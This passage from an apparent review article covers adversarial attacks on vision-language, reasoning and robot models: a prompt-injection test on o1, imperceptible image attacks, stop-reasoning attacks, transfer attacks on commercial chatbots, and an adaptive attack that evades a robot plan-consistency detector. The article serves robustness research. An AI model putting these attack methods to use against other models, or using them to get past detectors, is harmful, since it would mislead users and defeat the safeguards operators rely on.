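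Together, the two interventions make it plausible that an attacker could control how much a newer model reasons. But neither uses imperceptible pixel changes, so they don't show that faint noise in an image can switch the reasoning off. In models with a separate reasoning section, the noise would have to make the model end that section almost immediately, which a user might not notice. Kumar and colleagues point out that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the reasoning tokens, so the provider would largely be responsible for checking those models for missing reasoning.

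## When reasoning helps against altered images, and when it does not

The models that Wang and colleagues attacked wrote only a few sentences before answering. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write far more, and the operator can vary the amount. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers varied it to test whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to mislead.

### Text attacks and altered images on o1

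Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, first attacked two versions of o1 with text. In one set of tasks, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and an instruction to ignore a marked block of text. The attacker could write anything in that block and tried, for instance, to make the model answer 42. OpenAI had not trained the models to resist these attacks, yet on many tasks the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. It did not fall when the rule the models had to follow was vague, for example when a request had both harmless and harmful uses.

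One published example shows how reasoning helped. The attacker had filled the block with problems that all had the answer 42. In its reasoning, the model described this pattern, noted that it was inside the block, and solved the real problem, 66 × 53 = 3,498.

For images, Zaremba and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered in 2023, with a budget of 16, to mislead Google's chatbot Bard. A version of o1 that accepts images had to name the object in each picture. Longer reasoning helped much less here. The error rate fell from 46% to 39%, according to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). That is a difference of about 14 pictures. More reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered photographs, so part of the gain may not have come from resisting the attack. The photographs were also a mild test, because nobody had adapted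 them to o1.

The contrast probably arises because o1 can read an attack made of words and compare it with the instructions it was given. A pixel change contains no text for o1 to reject, and the reasoning starts from the misread image.

Zaremba and colleagues also found a text counterpart to the stop-reasoning attack. They combined a prompt that made the model reason less with 64 examples of the wrong behaviour. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on the larger o1-preview. Here too, unusually short reasoning could serve as a warning. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Longer reasoning therefore helps on average, but an attacker may gain by making it either shorter or longer.

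### Training the model to read altered images

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning protects a model only once training has made it robust enough to read the altered image. They tested this on the Attack-Bard photographs by comparing the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with two adversarially trained versions, FARE and Delta2. FARE's makers fine-tuned its encoder on altered images with a budget of 2. Delta2 had much more adversarial training, with a budget of 8, in both its encoder and its later training on instructions.

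Each model chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after writing up to 500 tokens. McDonald and colleagues also had two much larger models without adversarial training choose from 1,000 labels. The table gives accuracy in percent. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one on the altered images if CoT had no effect.

| Model | Unaltered, no CoT | Unaltered, CoT | Altered, no CoT | Altered, CoT | p-value |
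|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 | 0.042 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 0.0046 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 0.0045 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 0.013 |

McDonald and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, so only the gains for the two adversarially trained models, FARE and Delta2, counted as significant. This does not establish that CoT helps those models more than it helps ordinary LLaVA. With CoT, ordinary LLaVA gained 13 pictures, FARE 19 and Delta2 22, and in a sample of 200 pictures the differences between these gains could easily be due to chance.

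The apparent benefit of CoT also depends on how it is measured. CoT removed 10% of the ordinary model's errors on altered images, 22% of FARE's and 29% of Delta2's, so it seems to help the adversarially trained models more. But relative to each model's accuracy without CoT, the gain was 17% to 18% for all three. This suggests a simpler explanation, that reasoning improves answers about images a model can already read, and adversarial training increases the number of such images. Either way, adversarial training had a larger effect than CoT, since FARE and Delta2 without CoT were more accurate on the altered images than ordinary LLaVA with CoT.

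A further experiment separated image description from reasoning. The three LLaVA models described the altered photographs in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw only the descriptions, chose the labels with either little or much reasoning. Ordinary LLaVA described a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both levels of reasoning. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the coot with much. Across all the images, more reasoning did not help when the descriptions came from ordinary LLaVA, because they had lost information that reasoning could not restore.

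McDonald and colleagues then tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model already trained to reason with reinforcement learning. They forced it to use a set number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per picture. The original model gained little from this, but a version with an adversarially fine-tuned encoder gained significantly. One altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The fine-tuned version's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original's reasoning mentioned it four times and described it as absent, and the model answered wrongly.

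The fine-tuned versions trained with a budget of 4 gained less from extra reasoning, though they started with higher accuracy on altered images and lower accuracy on unaltered ones. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. More reasoning therefore does not necessarily make a robust model more robust.

All of these reasoning tests used the Attack-Bard photographs, which carry transfer attacks from 2023. Those attacks were not aimed at the models' reasoning, and they neither stop a rationale nor target its crucial words. McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, but replaced reasoning with a sentence in the prompt that stated the correct answer. Repeating that sentence five times raised the number of PGD steps needed for a wrong answer from 25 to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA, with a very large budget of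 64. This supports the idea that a robust model makes better use of correct text. The tests do not show what would happen if an attacker could change that text, which is possible when the model writes its own rationale.

The hypothesis also only partly fits Wang and colleagues' results. It fits their results on ImageNet questions, where CoT gave almost no protection. It does not fit LLaVA's large gain on ScienceQA under a white-box attack, since that model had an ordinary encoder. Some of that gain may come from weaknesses in the attack, and some from school knowledge that a pixel change does not erase.

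### Resistance in the language part

An ordinary encoder would matter less if the language part could correct a misread image. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that resistance lies largely in the language part. They altered 200 photographs, with a budget of 16, to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each one as "A coconut." They first attacked the encoder alone, then refined the image against the whole model. They tracked how highly the model ranked "coconut" among all possible tokens across the 28 layers of the language part.

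When the image entered the language part, "coconut" had moved up the ranking on average for both the susceptible and the resistant photographs. By the last layer, compared with the unaltered photographs, it was still about 3,750 places higher for the susceptible ones but about 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language part amplifies the false signal in some cases and suppresses it in others.

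The way they sorted the photographs weakens this conclusion. They called a photograph resistant if the first attack, which targeted only the encoder, did not reach its goal. That happened with 153 photographs, so in most cases the difference began in the encoder. The attack succeeded on the other 47, and "coconut" appeared in the model's description of 38 of them. The remaining nine are the best test of the theory, because the attack on the encoder succeeded but the word did not appear in the description. Yet the last layer did not suppress "coconut" in those nine, since it still ranked the word about 3,230 places higher than normal.

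Another of the study's measurements looks faulty. After the model had written "A", the reported rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for every photograph, altered or not, so the rank apparently did not depend on the image. The study tested one model with one target phrase, and the model wrote captions without reasoning. The results make it plausible that the model's language part does some correcting, but they give little reason to expect longer reasoning to strengthen that correction.

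### Recent commercial models

Transfer attacks have improved since Attack-Bard. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Stop-Think team) presents M-Attack-V2, which alters a picture so that a commercial model describes it as a different picture chosen by the attacker. This is harder than causing just any error. In the October 2026 revision, with a budget of 16, the attack succeeded on 60% of 100 picture pairs with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 76% with GPT-6 Luna, 95% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 98% with Grok 4.7. A language model judged whether each description matched the chosen picture.

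The attack's success rate varies between runs. On GPT-6 Astra, it was 53% in a test with 1,000 pairs and 68% in a separate series of tests. In that series, it fell to 44% at a budget of 8 and 13% at a budget of 4. Human viewers who knew that some pictures had been altered recognised 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8.

Reasoning did little to protect o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. The attack succeeded on 98% of pairs. In some cases o3 detected odd details, and in one it enlarged the suspicious area and labeled it uncertain, but its final answer still resembled the attacker's picture.

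Zhao and colleagues did not test any model with reasoning both on and off. They ran the GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low reasoning effort, so their results don't show that reasoning caused the attack's lower success on GPT-6. In their closest comparison, they ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and the attack succeeded on 100% of pairs at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high.

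With success so close to 100%, a small benefit would be hard to see. By a stricter measure, the share of descriptions with at least half of the chosen picture's keywords, success fell from 79% at low effort to 73% at medium and 71% at high. This drop may show a slight benefit, but with 100 pairs it could also be chance. The task matters too, since describing a picture is closer to the ImageNet questions than to ScienceQA.

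### Models that crop the image while reasoning

Some models re-examine part of the image as they reason. VisCoT marks the region that matters for the question, crops it, and uses both the crop and the full image to answer. The crop might recover details that the model missed in the full image, but it comes from the same altered image, and a wrong crop can mislead the model further.

In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, each with and without cropping, on four sets of questions, about birds, receipts, documents and text in photographs. They changed the pictures in 12 ways, eight of them ordinary disturbances such as noise and blur and four of them gradient attacks, for a total of 96 settings. Accuracy fell by an average of 26.3% of its starting value with cropping and 18.6% without it. (The detailed results give about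 20% for the second figure.) The models with cropping were still more accurate on the changed pictures in 79 of the 96 settings.

A model that crops the image can lose more accuracy under attack and still end up more accurate, because cropping raises its accuracy before the image is altered. In one gradient attack on VisCoT with the bird questions, accuracy fell from 76% to 66% with cropping and from 58% to 56% without it. The final accuracy matters more to a user who wants correct answers, while the size of the drop matters more to someone asking whether reasoning itself adds resistance. Judged by the size of the drop, cropping did not add resistance in this attack.

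The gradient attacks show a weaker version of the same pattern:

| Type of change | Settings | Larger relative drop with cropping | Higher accuracy with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disturbances | 64 | 44 | 54 |
| Gradient attacks | 32 | 20 | 25 |

In three of the remaining gradient settings the two accuracies were equal. The average drop under gradient attacks was 43% with cropping and 38% without it, so much of the overall difference comes from ordinary noise and blur. (Xu and colleagues state that the drop was larger in 70 of all 96 settings, but their detailed results show 64.)

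Xu and colleagues attribute the fragility to the crops. Accuracy dropped more when the model marked the wrong region, and it dropped further when they disturbed the crop as well as the full picture. Adding crops from a separate object detector raised accuracy by 6% on average. They designed their gradient attacks only to change the encoder's output for the full picture, so an attacker who also tried to move the crop away from the relevant object might do more damage.

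### Robots that reason before they move

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and some of them reason first. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares three vision-language-action models on simulated tasks such as picking up an object and placing it in a basket. OpenVLA-OFT does not reason, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan first, and RD-VLA reasons without words by passing its internal numbers through the same layers 12 times.

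The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The single-step attack is the method of Goodfellow and colleagues. PGD took 10 steps, and both attacks had a budget of 8.

| Model | Reasoning | No attack | Random noise | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA | Written | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
| RD-VLA | Hidden | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2* | 0.0 |

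*Trinh and colleagues computed these images on DeepThinkVLA, so this figure is not comparable with the others in its column.

The model with written reasoning did best under PGD but did worse than the model without reasoning under the single-step attack, so the ranking depends on the strength of the attack. PGD ran for only 10 steps, and a longer attack might lower the 49.8% as well.

These figures also don't isolate the effect of writing a plan. The models differ in size (about 3 billion, 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, in the order of the table) and in how they turn their calculations into movements. DeepThinkVLA picks each movement from a fixed set of values, so a small internal change may not alter the movement. When Trinh and colleagues switched off its written reasoning and added random noise, success differed by only 1.5 points, well within chance. They don't describe a similar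 test under PGD, where the gap between the models was largest.

RD-VLA's failure shows that extra computation before acting can leave a robot very fragile. PGD reduced success to zero and changed the movements by almost the same amount whether the model ran 4, 8 or 12 rounds of computation. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the model's design and does not build up from round to round.

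A written plan might also help detect attacks, because software can check whether the robot's movement matches it. Trinh and colleagues tested such a check, using a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.996 against a simple corruption of the plan, but 0.493 against an adaptive attack designed with the check in mind.

An attacker can also exploit the plan. TRAP, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, showed that a visible patch can redirect a robot through its written reasoning. Unlike the faint noise in the other attacks, the patch is not limited to small pixel changes, but people near the robot may notice it.
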